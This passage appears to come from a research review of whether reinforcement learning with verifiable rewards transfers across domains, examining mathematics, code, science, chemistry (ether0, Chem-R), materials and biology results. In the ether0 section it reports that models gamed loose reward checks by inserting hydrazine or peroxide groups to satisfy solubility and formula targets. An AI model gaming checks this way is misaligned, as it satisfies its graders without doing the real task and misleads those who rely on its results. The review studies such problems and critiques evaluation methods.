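If that were right, knowledge training should also have helped with code, and it didn't. It should certainly have helped with knowledge-intensive tests, but the model got worse at them, even though its average reward on the training questions rose by 71% during the run, compared with 9.7% in the mathematics run and 21.7% in the code run. This suggests that the training questions and the tests had little in common beyond the label "knowledge".

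The gain in mathematics may also have a simpler explanation that has little to do with the subject of training. All three runs raised the AIME 2024 score, from 27.9 to 31.9 after training on mathematics, 29.6 after code and 32.3 after knowledge questions. Training limited the model to 8,192 tokens, so it may have learned to finish sooner. Comparing answer lengths before and after training would help to check this.

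The released models don't give the theory much support. The June version reports that models trained on general subjects gained an average of 21.4 points in mathematics and 12.2 in code. Nemotron-Nano, which rose from 2.9 to 56.2 on AIME 2024, accounts for much of this. Fino1 did not improve on any mathematics test, and a model trained for chat got worse on most of the coding tests. Practice at following instructions seems unlikely to have taught Nemotron-Nano that much mathematics, and the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also includes the effect of any other training Nvidia gave the model.

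The division into structured and unstructured reasoning also conflates how a model must reason through a task with what it must know. Legal questions may call for flexible interpretation, but they also require knowledge of the law, which mathematics problems don't supply. Training on puzzles that need no specialist knowledge would isolate the effect of structure better. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues train on constraint-satisfaction puzzles to study transfer to mathematics.

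### Another algorithm, another model and longer training

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and again found that the model improved more in mathematics than elsewhere. They also used GRPO to train a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its out-of-domain average rose by 1.41 points. The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain change was about five points, similar to Qwen's, which they took as a sign that Llama generalized no better.

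But Llama did improve outside mathematics, which the gap obscures. Its pattern was nearly the reverse of Qwen's. Llama improved on four of the five knowledge tests, rising from 20.1 to 53.5 on MedQA, but fell from 56.1 to 39.5 on MBPP, a coding test. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine, so it probably learned to give answers that the scoring program could read. Whatever the cause, the result doesn't fit the claim that mathematics helps code and not knowledge-intensive work.

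Longer training on mathematics widened the gap for Qwen:

| Training steps | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 | 2.06 |
| 600 (one pass through the data) | +4.53 | −0.92 | 5.45 |
| 1,200 (two passes) | +4.72 | −1.47 | 6.19 |

The gap widened during the first pass mostly because mathematics scores rose, and during the second mostly because scores elsewhere fell further. FinBench again accounts for much of the loss. Its score fell to 50.0 after half a pass, then to 49.1, 47.7 and 46.9 after each further half, while LegalBench stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. FinBench's steady decline is the study's best evidence of real forgetting, although it is only one test.

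However, these later results have a measurement problem. The main mathematics run and the 600-step model used the same training method and roughly the same amount of training, but the main run scored 87.1 on MATH500 and the 600-step model scored 72.6, below the starting model's 84.2. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, the 600-step model led 77.5 to 68.8. The DAPO model also scored unusually low on MATH500, at 72.4. It seems more likely that testing conditions changed than that training sharply lowered scores on one mathematics test while raising them on the others.

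The discrepancy makes it uncertain whether training on mathematics helps this small model with code. The main run's unweighted average over the seven coding tests rose by 1.8 points, but the 600-step model's fell by 0.8.

### Why the Qwen3-14B experiment reached a different conclusion

Huan and colleagues found gains on every test after training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, whereas Hu and colleagues found an average loss outside mathematics. The most obvious difference is size, since the Qwen3 model has about nine times as many parameters as the one Hu and colleagues trained. A larger model may have more knowledge that improved reasoning can use. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter Llama model also improved outside mathematics.

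The starting models' earlier training probably matters more. Qwen3-14B-Base had not been trained to reason at length, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to do so from DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model started with higher mathematics scores on both MATH500 (84.2 against 60.4) and AIME 2024 (27.9 against 13.0). RLVR then added only 4.0 points to its AIME score, but 42.7 points to the larger model's.

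Like Gemma in the Berkeley experiment, the small model had less to gain from RLVR and so less to carry over. However, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* finds that scores after SFT don't reliably predict how much RLVR will add, so a high starting score doesn't always mean a small gain.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Huan and colleagues included planning and graduate-level science but not law or finance, while Hu and colleagues did the opposite. The results are closer where the tests are similar. Both mathematics-trained models improved on LiveCodeBench, by 10.9 and 2.8 points, and neither changed much on medical questions.

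The method of averaging also matters. On the six coding tests where the small model's starting score was above zero, its mathematics run has a Transferability Index of about +207, well above the +79.6 that Huan and colleagues reported for other reasoning tasks. On the five knowledge tests, its index is about −67. The small gain in mathematics inflates both figures, but they show that the same run can look like strong transfer or clear forgetting depending on the tests.

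The two studies are compatible if training on mathematics mainly helps models that have not yet learned to reason at length, and helps most on tasks where working through the steps is the main difficulty. Researchers could test this by using the same mathematics problems to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and a version of it already taught to reason, then giving both models every test from the two studies.

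## Science questions as one of several training domains

None of the controlled runs by Huan, Hu and their colleagues used science on its own. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (NeurIPS 2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared a model trained on science alone with models trained on five other subjects. They found that science questions improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics problems did, but improved everything else only slightly. This study is separate from the Berkeley follow-up, whose first author is also named Cheng.

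### The Guru dataset

Their dataset, Guru, contains about 92,000 problems in six subjects. The verifier depends on the subject:

| Subject | Problems | Content | How the verifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54,400 | Mostly competition problems | Compares the boxed answer with the reference, allowing for different notation |
| Code | 18,100 | Programming exercises and contest problems | Runs the program, which must pass every test |
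| Science | 3,600 | University and PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology | A 1.5-billion-parameter model compares the boxed answer with the reference |
| Logic | 6,300 | Grid, ordering and graph puzzles, and ARC-AGI pattern puzzles | Matches the answer between special tags |
| Simulation | 3,700 | Predicting the output or input of a Python program without running it | Requires an exact match in a JSON block |
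| Tables | 6,100 | Questions about tables with several levels of headings | Uses the same program as mathematics |

Cheng and colleagues drew 3,000 problems from each subject and used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on each set. They also trained one copy on all 18,000 problems together. The table shows their reported gains over the starting model, in points, with each run's result on its own subject in italics.

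| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | *17.0* | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | *9.3* | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | *3.7* | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | *25.4* | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | *8.0* | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | *23.2* |
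| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

The model's performance in mathematics, code or science improved when it trained on either of the other two, according to *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on data from the same domain.

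Mathematics and science improved whatever the model trained on, which describes the results more accurately than treating mathematics, code and science as a close group. Mathematics gained more from simulation and tables than from code, and code gained more from logic, simulation and tables than from mathematics or science.

The evidence that code benefits from training on other subjects is weaker. Code gained 4.2 points on average from the other five subjects, and tables gained 4.3, but the researchers count only code as benefiting from outside training. This is because their chart shades each gain relative to the other gains on the same tests. Code gained 9.3 points from its own data and tables gained 23.2 from theirs, so a gain of about four points looks larger for code.

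None of the 30 cross-subject results is negative, but the researchers selected model versions in a way that makes losses harder to see. They ran 13 tests every ten training steps and reported the version of each model with the best average score. This favours high scores and discards any version that had begun to lose earlier abilities.

Forgetting did occur in a related experiment. The researchers trained the same 7B model for 200 steps on mathematics problems, using either the full range of difficulty or mostly hard ones. Training on mostly hard problems gave better mathematics scores, including 21.7 against 15.8 on AIME 2024. But that model did worse on HumanEval, a set of basic programming problems. Its best score was 73.1, against 82.3 for the other model, and its accuracy there collapsed after about 100 steps.

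### Training on science alone

Guru's science questions are exam-style questions rather than research tasks. They come from a collection of 232,000 question-and-answer pairs taken from the web. Cheng and colleagues kept university and PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They then kept only those that a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, answered correctly much more often than a 7B model did, so every question had a known answer that an existing model could already find. These questions are quite different from tasks in ether0's training, such as designing a molecule with a chosen solubility.

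Scientific knowledge probably explains little of the large 16.5-point gain in mathematics. Physics and chemistry exams involve a lot of algebra and arithmetic, so the model was partly practising mathematics. Both subjects also required the final answer in a box. Training the model to predict the output of Python programs, which involves no science, raised the mathematics score by 13.4 points.

Answer length is another possible explanation. During training, answers grew longer in the science run, stayed about the same in the simulation run, and became shorter in the runs on tables, code and logic. The gains in mathematics follow the same order, with 16.5 for science, 13.4 for simulation, and 11.5, 5.9 and 5.8 for the other three. Five runs are too few to establish a cause, but one would expect this pattern if practice at working through problems at length helps with mathematics.

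Excluding mathematics and the domain used for training, the science run gained an average of only 2.0 points across code, logic, simulation and tables, while the simulation run gained 6.7 points across code, logic, science and tables. Training on science questions therefore helped little outside science and mathematics in this experiment, although the gain in mathematics raises its overall average.

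The science run also raised the science score less than any other run did. The difference may be noise, because the test used only 200 questions and the gap between the smallest gain (3.7 points) and the largest (7.7) is eight questions. The test also matched the training poorly, because it came from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice set covering 285 graduate disciplines, many of them far from physics, chemistry or biology.

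Adding science to a larger mixture gave no consistent advantage in science either. The researchers trained 7B and 32B models on all of Guru, where about 4% of the problems are science problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the 7B model scored 40.8, ahead of two mathematics-trained models from the same base, which scored 37.6 and 36.0. The 32B model scored 50.6, between its two mathematics-trained counterparts at 55.7 and 46.5.

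### Does pretraining explain the pattern?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost any subject can draw out that knowledge. They suggest it included less logic, simulation and tabular data, so the model had to learn these from data specific to each. On the project's website, they more cautiously call pretraining a possible reason for the difference.

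Their best evidence comes from Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model caught up with the trained model at 64 attempts, which suggests that training mostly made existing ability more reliable. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, the trained model stayed ahead. The 32B base model also never caught up on AIME, so even in mathematics, greater reliability doesn't explain every result.

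The researchers did not measure how much of each subject the pretraining data contained, and the simulation results fit their explanation poorly. Simulation problems consist of Python programs, which are common in pretraining data, so if familiar material were enough, simulation should have gained from training on other subjects, as code did. The explanation can hold only if what matters is familiarity with the task of tracing a program, which is harder to establish.

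Difficulty explains much of the same pattern. Training on other subjects readily raised scores on the easier mathematics and code tests but helped much less on AIME and LiveCodeBench, even though pretraining covered the same subjects in both cases. Scores hardly changed on the tests where they started lowest, such as ARC-AGI and program prediction.

Answer format may also have hidden some transfer to logic. Guru's zebra test gives partial credit, so filling in the grid at random should score several per cent. Yet three released 7B models trained on mathematics or science and related subjects scored between 0.07 and 1.0 per cent, probably because the scoring program couldn't read their answers. A fair test of the pretraining explanation would compare models with known differences in pretraining data, using tests of similar difficulty and answer formats the models can already handle.

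### Different results from the same starting model

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the same Qwen2.5-7B base model, as well as its instruction-trained version, on mathematics, code or puzzles. Their main mathematics set and much of their code came from sources that Guru also used. Even so, several results point the other way:

| Training and test | Guru, base model | Li and colleagues, base model | Li and colleagues, instruction-trained |
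|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics to code | +2.6 | −6.9 | −7.0 |
| Code to mathematics | +5.9 | −3.3 | +1.5 |
| Mathematics to logic puzzles | +1.5 | +15.0 | +6.5 |
| Code to logic puzzles | +1.0 | +13.5 | +4.0 |

The gain on puzzles comes largely from a zebra puzzle test on which the base model scored 0.3. Its score rose to 21.5 after training on mathematics and to 31.2 after training on code. The instruction-trained version scored 31.5 before any of this training, and even training directly on similar puzzles raised the base model only to 34.6. Most of the base model's improvement therefore probably came from learning to give a usable answer.

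The loss in coding is just as uneven. After mathematics training, the base model rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on HumanEval but fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on MBPP. The model is unlikely to have become both better and much worse at simple programming. Li and colleagues found that scores fell severely when the prompt template used in testing differed from the one used in training. They also attribute the code-trained base model's losses in mathematics to inconsistent answer formats.

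A narrow training set can make this much worse. When the base model trained only on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, its HumanEval score fell from 70.1 to 23.8. The instruction-trained version's score fell only from 82.9 to 79.9 after the same training. The base model did better with puzzle training, and one puzzle set raised its MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4.

### Transfer between generated tasks

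Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, avoided fixed question sets by writing programs that generate new problems and check the answers. Their library has more than 100 kinds of task. For the transfer experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time, tested it on others, and ran each evaluation three times. The changes, in points, were:

| Trained on | Change on other categories |
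|---|---|
| Algebra | Arithmetic +16.6, algorithms +7.2, games +0.8, ARC −2.3 |
| Algorithms | Algebra +29.1, geometry +22.3, arithmetic +15.6 |
| Logic | Cognition +13.3, graphs +9.1, algorithms +2.9, games −0.8 |
| Games | Algebra +21.8, cognition +13.1, geometry +6.0, graphs +2.7, ARC −2.2 |

Thirteen of the 16 cross-category results are gains, but the four training categories and eight test categories allow 29 such pairs, and the 13 missing results could change the overall pattern.

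The games run is the most revealing because the model made little progress at games, yet its algebra score rose from 23.8 to 45.6. That gain can't have come from new skill at games. Training also gave a small reward for correct formatting, which may explain part of the gain even though the tests scored only accuracy. The geometry score started at 0.8, so better formatting could have raised it considerably.

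Results on outside tests were more modest. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3B models, Qwen and Llama, on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error of about 1.2. On MATH, a harder set, Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama 1.1, so the benefit depended heavily on the starting model even within mathematics.

### Twelve pairs with a guaranteed minimum

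A generalization bound is a minimum level of performance that holds with a stated probability. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) calculated such bounds for Qwen3.5-4B after training it separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL queries. They then tested each trained model on the other three domains, for a total of twelve pairs of training and test domains.

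For a new domain, the bound is the measured accuracy minus an allowance for sampling error:

bound = accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here *m* is the number of questions, *n* is the number of answers per question and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 4,096 questions, 64 answers per question and the 5% chance of error used in the main results, the allowance is about 2.4 points, so the cross-domain bounds are close to ordinary test scores.

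Nine of the twelve bounds were above the starting model's score. Mathematics was the strongest training source. It improved all three other domains and raised general knowledge by 25.9 points. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of the other sources on mathematics as neutral or negative. SQL had the worst effect, at −4.0 points. If they compared each bound with the starting model's plain accuracy, as they do in their main results, the measured drop from SQL training was about 1.6 points.

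The trained models tested were heavily compressed copies. The researchers trained a teacher with RLVR, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The whole change from mathematics training fits in 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. That is far too little to hold much new knowledge of medicine or law, so the 25.9-point gain must come mostly from better use of what the model already knew, or from better formatting.

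Mathematics training may well have raised general-knowledge scores partly by teaching the model to box its answers, since the general-knowledge test accepted only an exact match inside a box. But formatting can't fully explain the gain, because general-knowledge training used the same box and did not improve mathematics scores by a comparable amount.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Gains are more common than losses in three of the four studies, though some of the largest gains start from implausibly low scores. Training on other domains helps least on tasks with unusual requirements. In Guru, training on other subjects raised program prediction scores by at most 2.5 points. On SQL, no model trained on another domain had a bound above 13%, compared with 56% for the model trained on SQL.

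The studies disagree most about mathematics. In Guru, mathematics gained more from training on other subjects than any other subject did, but mathematics training raised the other five subjects by only 2.7 points on average. Zhu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their result also conflicts with the earlier study by Hu and colleagues, on which Zhu and Kang both worked, where mathematics training gave no clear benefit on knowledge-intensive tests. The general-knowledge set in the 2026 paper shares two sources with those tests, MedQA and LegalBench, so the choice of subject probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The starting models and the scoring are more likely causes.

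Whether science training helps mathematics is also less settled than Guru's 16.5 points suggest. Hu and colleagues found that knowledge-intensive questions helped mathematics slightly, while Zhu and colleagues found no such benefit from general knowledge. One likely reason for the difference is that Guru's physics and chemistry problems probably require a good deal of calculation, whereas questions about law, medicine and general knowledge mostly don't.

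## Chemistry and materials: what ether0 gained and lost

Training on Guru's exam-style science questions was partly practice at mathematics. Designing a molecule has much less in common with mathematics, so it better tests whether skill in a science carries over. FutureHouse released ether0, its chemistry model, in June 2025. The training turned Mistral Small, a general model, into one that is strong at organic chemistry but can no longer hold a conversation. ether0's developers did not report how the training affected the model's mathematics or programming.

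### Molecules as text

ether0 reads and writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that spells out atoms and bonds as a line of characters. Ethanol is CCO, which stands for two carbons and an oxygen and leaves the hydrogens implicit. Brackets mark branches, so acetic acid is CC(=O)O. A pair of matching digits closes a ring, as in c1ccccc1 for benzene. A language model can therefore work on molecules as ordinary text, and standard chemistry software can check what it writes.

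Nearly all of ether0's training was on nine kinds of open-answer problem, such as predicting the product of a reaction, turning a chemical name into SMILES, or building a molecule with a given formula. Narayanan and colleagues count 375 tasks in the training data, but 364 of them are multiple-choice questions about properties, including 180 scents and 150 receptors. Those 364 tasks make up only about 2.5% of the problems, so the training was less varied than the task count suggests.

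In one kind of problem, the model must change a molecule to make it, for example, ten times as soluble in water while keeping its scaffold, the core of rings and the links between them. A program checks that the answer is a valid molecule with the right scaffold, and a trained predictor estimates its solubility. The program then breaks the molecule into rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, and the answer gets no reward if any of these is missing from a record of fragments found in known molecules.

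The developers added the fragment check because models had exploited looser checks by inserting hydrazine groups to raise the predicted solubility, or peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms in a formula. Even with the check, the model overused nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in a drug. Late in training, the developers added a bonus for correct answers without them.

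### Four stages of training

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1. The developers shortened these because long answers slowed training without improving accuracy, but tried to keep any checking and backtracking.

ether0's developers then used GRPO to train separate specialists, each on one task or a group of related tasks. The paper reports seven specialists, but its list of training settings has eight. Separate runs let the developers choose settings for each task, which worked more reliably than scheduling all the tasks within one run.

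The researchers merged the specialists by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the output of others. They collected correct answers from throughout the specialists' training and discarded those with poor reasoning or undesirable chemical groups. They then ran a second round of SFT on the remaining 186,010 answers and the original demonstrations.

The last stage was GRPO on all the tasks at once. It ran for 434 steps on 384 GPUs, with 768 questions per step and four answers to each, or about 1.3 million answers. Scores on some tasks, including solubility, had dropped when the developers merged the specialists, but they recovered in this stage. The final model matched or beat each specialist on its own task.

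The reasoning text got worse as accuracy improved. It began to include spelling mistakes, made-up chemical names and passages in other scripts. When the developers filtered out Arabic before merging the specialists, the model began to use Cyrillic instead. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so it didn't encourage readable reasoning.

### Gains in chemistry

ether0 scored higher on every open-answer task than the general models Narayanan and colleagues tested, which included OpenAI's o1 and versions of Anthropic's Claude. It also outscored models built for chemistry and four chemists who worked without databases or web searches. On multiple-choice questions, where it had far less training data, it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%.

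Some of ether0's lead on open-answer tasks probably comes from familiarity with the scoring. The test used the same fragment check that had rejected many answers on the formula and molecule-completion tasks during training. Only ether0 had been trained to satisfy that check.

Much of the improvement still looks like gained ability. In retrosynthesis, the model must work out which purchasable chemicals would react to give a target molecule. An early run without SFT began with no successes and learned to solve some of these problems. GRPO can't learn from failures alone, so the model must have occasionally succeeded by chance, but this is still much closer to learning a new skill than to using an old one more reliably.

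ether0's most striking result was in reaction prediction, where it named the exact main product of 70% of the test reactions after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a network built for this task, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions. When ether0's developers retrained it on the roughly 60,000 reactions in ether0's data, it never scored above 30%.

This comparison shows that ether0 used its chemistry data efficiently, but not that reasoning was the cause. ether0 started from a 24-billion-parameter model already trained on a broad range of text, while the retrained network was trained from scratch. The original Molecular Transformer was also tested on reactions from a different dataset than its training data, whereas ether0's training and test reactions came from the same dataset.

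### Reasoning helped on some tasks only

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Narayanan and colleagues trained another version on the same distillation data with the reasoning removed. The version that reasoned did better on most tasks. They also had a language model count four habits in ether0's reasoning as training progressed: backtracking, checking results, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. The tasks fell roughly into three groups:

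| Tasks | Four habits | Length of answers | Benefit from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula, functional groups | More frequent | Longer | Large |
| Chemical names, reaction prediction | Little change | Longer | Modest |
| Solubility, completing a SMILES string | Little change | Little change | None clear |

Checking and backtracking helped the model build molecules from a formula, probably because it could count atoms, find a mismatch and try again. But this behavior increased mainly on tasks where it helped earn rewards. If the training had taught a general habit of checking, it should have increased on the other tasks too, so there is little reason to expect it in programming or legal work without further training.

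ether0's most impressive result was in reaction prediction, which relied little on these habits. Most of that gain probably came from knowledge of how molecules react, which is of little use outside chemistry.

### What ether0 lost

According to Narayanan and colleagues, the training removed Mistral Small's general ability to follow instructions and chat, including over multiple turns. They also don't expect ether0 to do well in inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures, because they trained it mainly on organic molecules. They give no scores for these weaknesses. Neither the main paper nor its appendices include a test of mathematics or code, so ether0 is not evidence for or against transfer to those subjects.

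How much instruction-following ability ether0 lost is unknown, but the loss could be large. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, another reasoning model based on Mistral Small lost more than two thirds of its IFEval score.

The developers blame intensive reinforcement learning, but SFT may also have contributed. ether0 went through two rounds of SFT on about 200,000 answers in total, and SFT usually causes more forgetting than RLVR does. The SFT answers all concerned chemistry and followed one fixed layout, which RLVR reinforced by giving no reward to answers in any other layout.

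Scores from before and after each training stage would show where the damage happened. FutureHouse released the final weights, so other researchers can at least compare ether0 with Mistral Small on the same mathematics and coding tests. The scoring program would have to recognise the special markers that ether0 puts around its answers, or it could count correct answers as wrong.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken an ability closely tied to the trained task. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, which were not part of ether0's training. They used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded correct tool calls. Adding GRPO raised the share of correct final answers by 3.0 and 2.5 percentage points for two Qwen models. For a Llama model, it lowered the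 share from 69.5% to 64.0%, even though the tool calls improved.

The reward did not depend on the final answer, so nothing in that stage protected the model's ability to report results. The Llama drop is 11 questions out of 200 and could be partly chance. Dariani and colleagues measured only chemistry and say their method's transfer to other scientific tools is untested.

### ether0 on other chemistry tests

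ether0's gains were uneven even within organic chemistry. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, tested it on public chemistry benchmarks while evaluating a model of their own. These are some of their scores, converted to percentages:

| Task | ether0 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a reaction's product | 65 | 4 | 34 |
| Designing a molecule from a description | 30 | 7 | 22 |
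| Molecular properties (yes or no) | 64 | 68 | 63 |
| Selecting reagents | 21 | 26 | 13 |
| Retrosynthesis | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Whether a reaction has a high yield (yes or no) | 3 | 20 | 33 |
| Editing and generating molecules | 3 | 32 | not given |

ether0 did best on the first two tasks, which closely match tasks in its training. Its reaction score is also near the 70% from its own test, so that skill holds up on another set of reactions.

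FutureHouse also trained ether0 on retrosynthesis, but scored it differently from the public benchmark. FutureHouse accepted any route from purchasable chemicals that the Molecular Transformer predicted would work, while the benchmark accepts only the recorded starting materials. A low benchmark score therefore doesn't show that ether0's routes are bad. But FutureHouse's scoring may approve some routes that would fail, because the Molecular Transformer gets more than a third of test reactions wrong.

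ether0's 3% score on yield is hard to explain by poor chemistry, because the questions need only a yes or no. It may have failed to give a readable answer, although it scored 64% on yes-or-no questions about properties. The 3% on editing and generation is more surprising, since ether0's training included changing molecules and building them to specification. Unfamiliar instructions are a plausible cause here too. Wang and colleagues did not list scores for Mistral Small, so their results can't show how much ether0's training contributed to any of its scores.

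### Do chemistry tasks help one another?

Wang and colleagues built Chem-R from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three phases. SFT on plain questions and answers taught it chemical notation and common reactions. SFT on reasoning from a larger model taught it to work in steps, and GRPO then trained it on many tasks together.

The ether0 paper compares nine models trained on one chemistry task each with a single model trained on all nine. The shared model did better on four tasks, worse on four and the same on one, although the paper reports clear positive transfer between tasks. That model scored higher at selecting reagents (50 against 46) and retrosynthesis (28 against 26), but lower at designing molecules (35 against 40) and predicting reactions (69 against 75). The comparison came before the GRPO phase, so it is evidence about SFT, not RLVR.

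Another part of the study gives a better test of transfer from RLVR. The GRPO phase left out the tasks of editing and generating molecules, partly because they took too long to evaluate. The researchers also trained versions of Chem-R without one or both of the SFT phases. Assuming that GRPO omitted the same tasks in every version, any change in their scores must come from practice on other chemistry tasks:

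| Training before GRPO | Score before GRPO | Score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 30 |
| Reasoning examples | 37 | 38 |
| Plain questions and answers | 42 | 41 |
| Both | 41 | 42 |

Practice on other tasks helped a great deal when the model had no earlier chemistry training and made almost no difference when it had. The Llama without that training may have learned mainly to write valid SMILES and give a usable answer, which the other versions had already learned from SFT. In the mathematics experiments, too, transfer was largest in models that had not yet learned to answer well.

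Chem-R also improved on four design goals absent from its training. It succeeded at changing a molecule's solubility 83% of the time, compared with 10% for the original Llama. This is transfer to a similar task, since Chem-R had practised adjusting LogP, which measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water and is closely related to solubility. The result also reflects all three training phases, so RLVR may have contributed little.

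Chem-R's results are less favourable to reasoning in chemistry than ether0's. After supervised fine-tuning on plain questions and answers, before any training in reasoning, the model was within three points of the final Chem-R on seven of the nine tasks. The exceptions were predicting yields, where it scored 11 against the final model's 85, and selecting reagents, where it scored 55 against 69. If most of a chemistry model's ability comes from learned facts and patterns, its training may produce little that could help in other domains.

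### Stable scores after training on crystals

In *MAT-PREF*, Leung, Kim and Park (2026) trained a model on inorganic crystals, close to the area where FutureHouse expects ether0 to struggle. They also tested it on general science questions.

Their 10,837 multiple-choice questions ask which element to substitute into a crystal to achieve a goal. The goal concerns either formation energy, which indicates how stable the material is, or band gap, which largely determines whether it conducts electricity. The correct answers come from quantum-mechanical calculations in a public database. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by SFT on explanations from DeepSeek-R1 and then by GRPO. The scores are percentages:

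| Test | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| New materials from familiar crystal families | 44.9 | 65.2 |
| Materials from unfamiliar families | 47.9 | 71.6 |
| Band gaps of materials trained on only for formation energy | 50.2 | 60.0 |
| High-school chemistry (MMLU) | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| College chemistry (MMLU) | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.6 | 91.2 |

GRPO clearly helped with crystal families that were absent from training. The evidence of transfer from formation energy to band gap is weaker, because the training data also included 1,592 band-gap questions about other materials. The model could have learned about band gaps directly from those.

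Leung and colleagues argue that the SFT model could already produce the right answers and that GRPO made it choose them more consistently, because the SFT model gave the right answer at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time. But random guessing among four options would do equally well, since 1 − 0.75⁸ is also about 0.90. Taking the SFT model's most common answer from eight attempts closed only 11% to 28% of the gap between it and the GRPO model, so GRPO may also have taught the model something about crystals.

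On the three general tests, GRPO made almost no difference. The model gained seven correct answers on ARC-Challenge and three in high-school chemistry, but lost three in college chemistry. The net gain of seven in 1,475 questions could easily be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that GRPO preserved general reasoning. The scores support this for questions of this kind, because a model that had forgotten basic science could not score 91.2% on ARC-Challenge. They don't show that reasoning improved, which would require a clear rise over the score before GRPO. Limited room for improvement explains only part of this. The model could have gained less than ten points on ARC-Challenge, but it could have gained 38 on college chemistry, where its score fell.

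The tests could also miss a lot of forgetting. All three use multiple-choice questions, as the training did, so they would not reveal a loss of conversational ability like ether0's. The comparison also has no score for Qwen3-8B before SFT, so it would not show any damage from that stage.

GRPO also changed this model very little. It ran for 113 steps, adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and barely moved the output probabilities. ether0's specialists trained for up to 6,417 steps, and its final stage added another 434. This model's stable scores therefore don't contradict the large drops in ether0's scores after much longer training.

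Leung and colleagues compared the fully trained model with the original Qwen3-8B on 42 difficult chemistry questions. The trained model got six right and the original got two. Five of the six were among the 15 multiple-choice questions, where guessing among five options would get about three right. The original often failed to finish within the 4,096-token limit, so the trained model may have scored higher mostly because it reached an answer.

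## Biology: training on cell experiments and molecular sequences

Biologists have exposed millions of cells to drugs and recorded how the activity of thousands of genes changed. Each record can serve as a question with a measured answer, so the records give RLVR many training problems. Models trained on such problems, or on questions written from research papers, have improved at biological tasks they had not practised. There is almost no evidence of improvement outside biology, mostly because few researchers have looked for it. The developers of one model, PertMind, ran general tests, and its scores fell slightly.

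### From a drug experiment to a reward

In *PertMind*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict whether a drug raises, lowers or does not change a given gene's activity in a given cell line (a population of cells that laboratories can keep growing). The correct answers come from Tahoe-100M, an atlas of drug experiments with about 100 million single-cell profiles.

A gene counts as "Up" if its activity rose by at least half and "Down" if it fell by at least a third, provided the change was statistically significant. It counts as "No" if its activity changed by less than about 15% and there was no statistical sign of an effect. The researchers dropped all other cases from both training and testing. This makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier than real use, where nobody knows in advance whether a gene's response will be clear.

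Suppose a training question asks what vemurafenib, a cancer drug, does to MKI67, a gene that is active in dividing cells. A retrieval program first adds background to the prompt, including the drug's known targets, the gene's function, the results of similar experiments, and up to three pathways (networks of interacting molecules) that contain the gene. The prompt does not include the measured answer.

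The model then predicts whether each pathway becomes more or less active, explains how the drug could affect the gene, and ends with Up, Down or No. It might reason that vemurafenib blocks a growth signal, so the cells divide less and MKI67 falls. The reward is

R = R_gene + 0.15 × R_pathway + 0.05 × R_format

R_gene is 1 if the final label matches the measurement and 0 otherwise. R_pathway compares the pathway predictions with how the other genes in each pathway responded, and R_format checks the layout. A fully correct answer earns 1.20, and getting only the label wrong reduces that to 0.20. The reward does not check the explanation.

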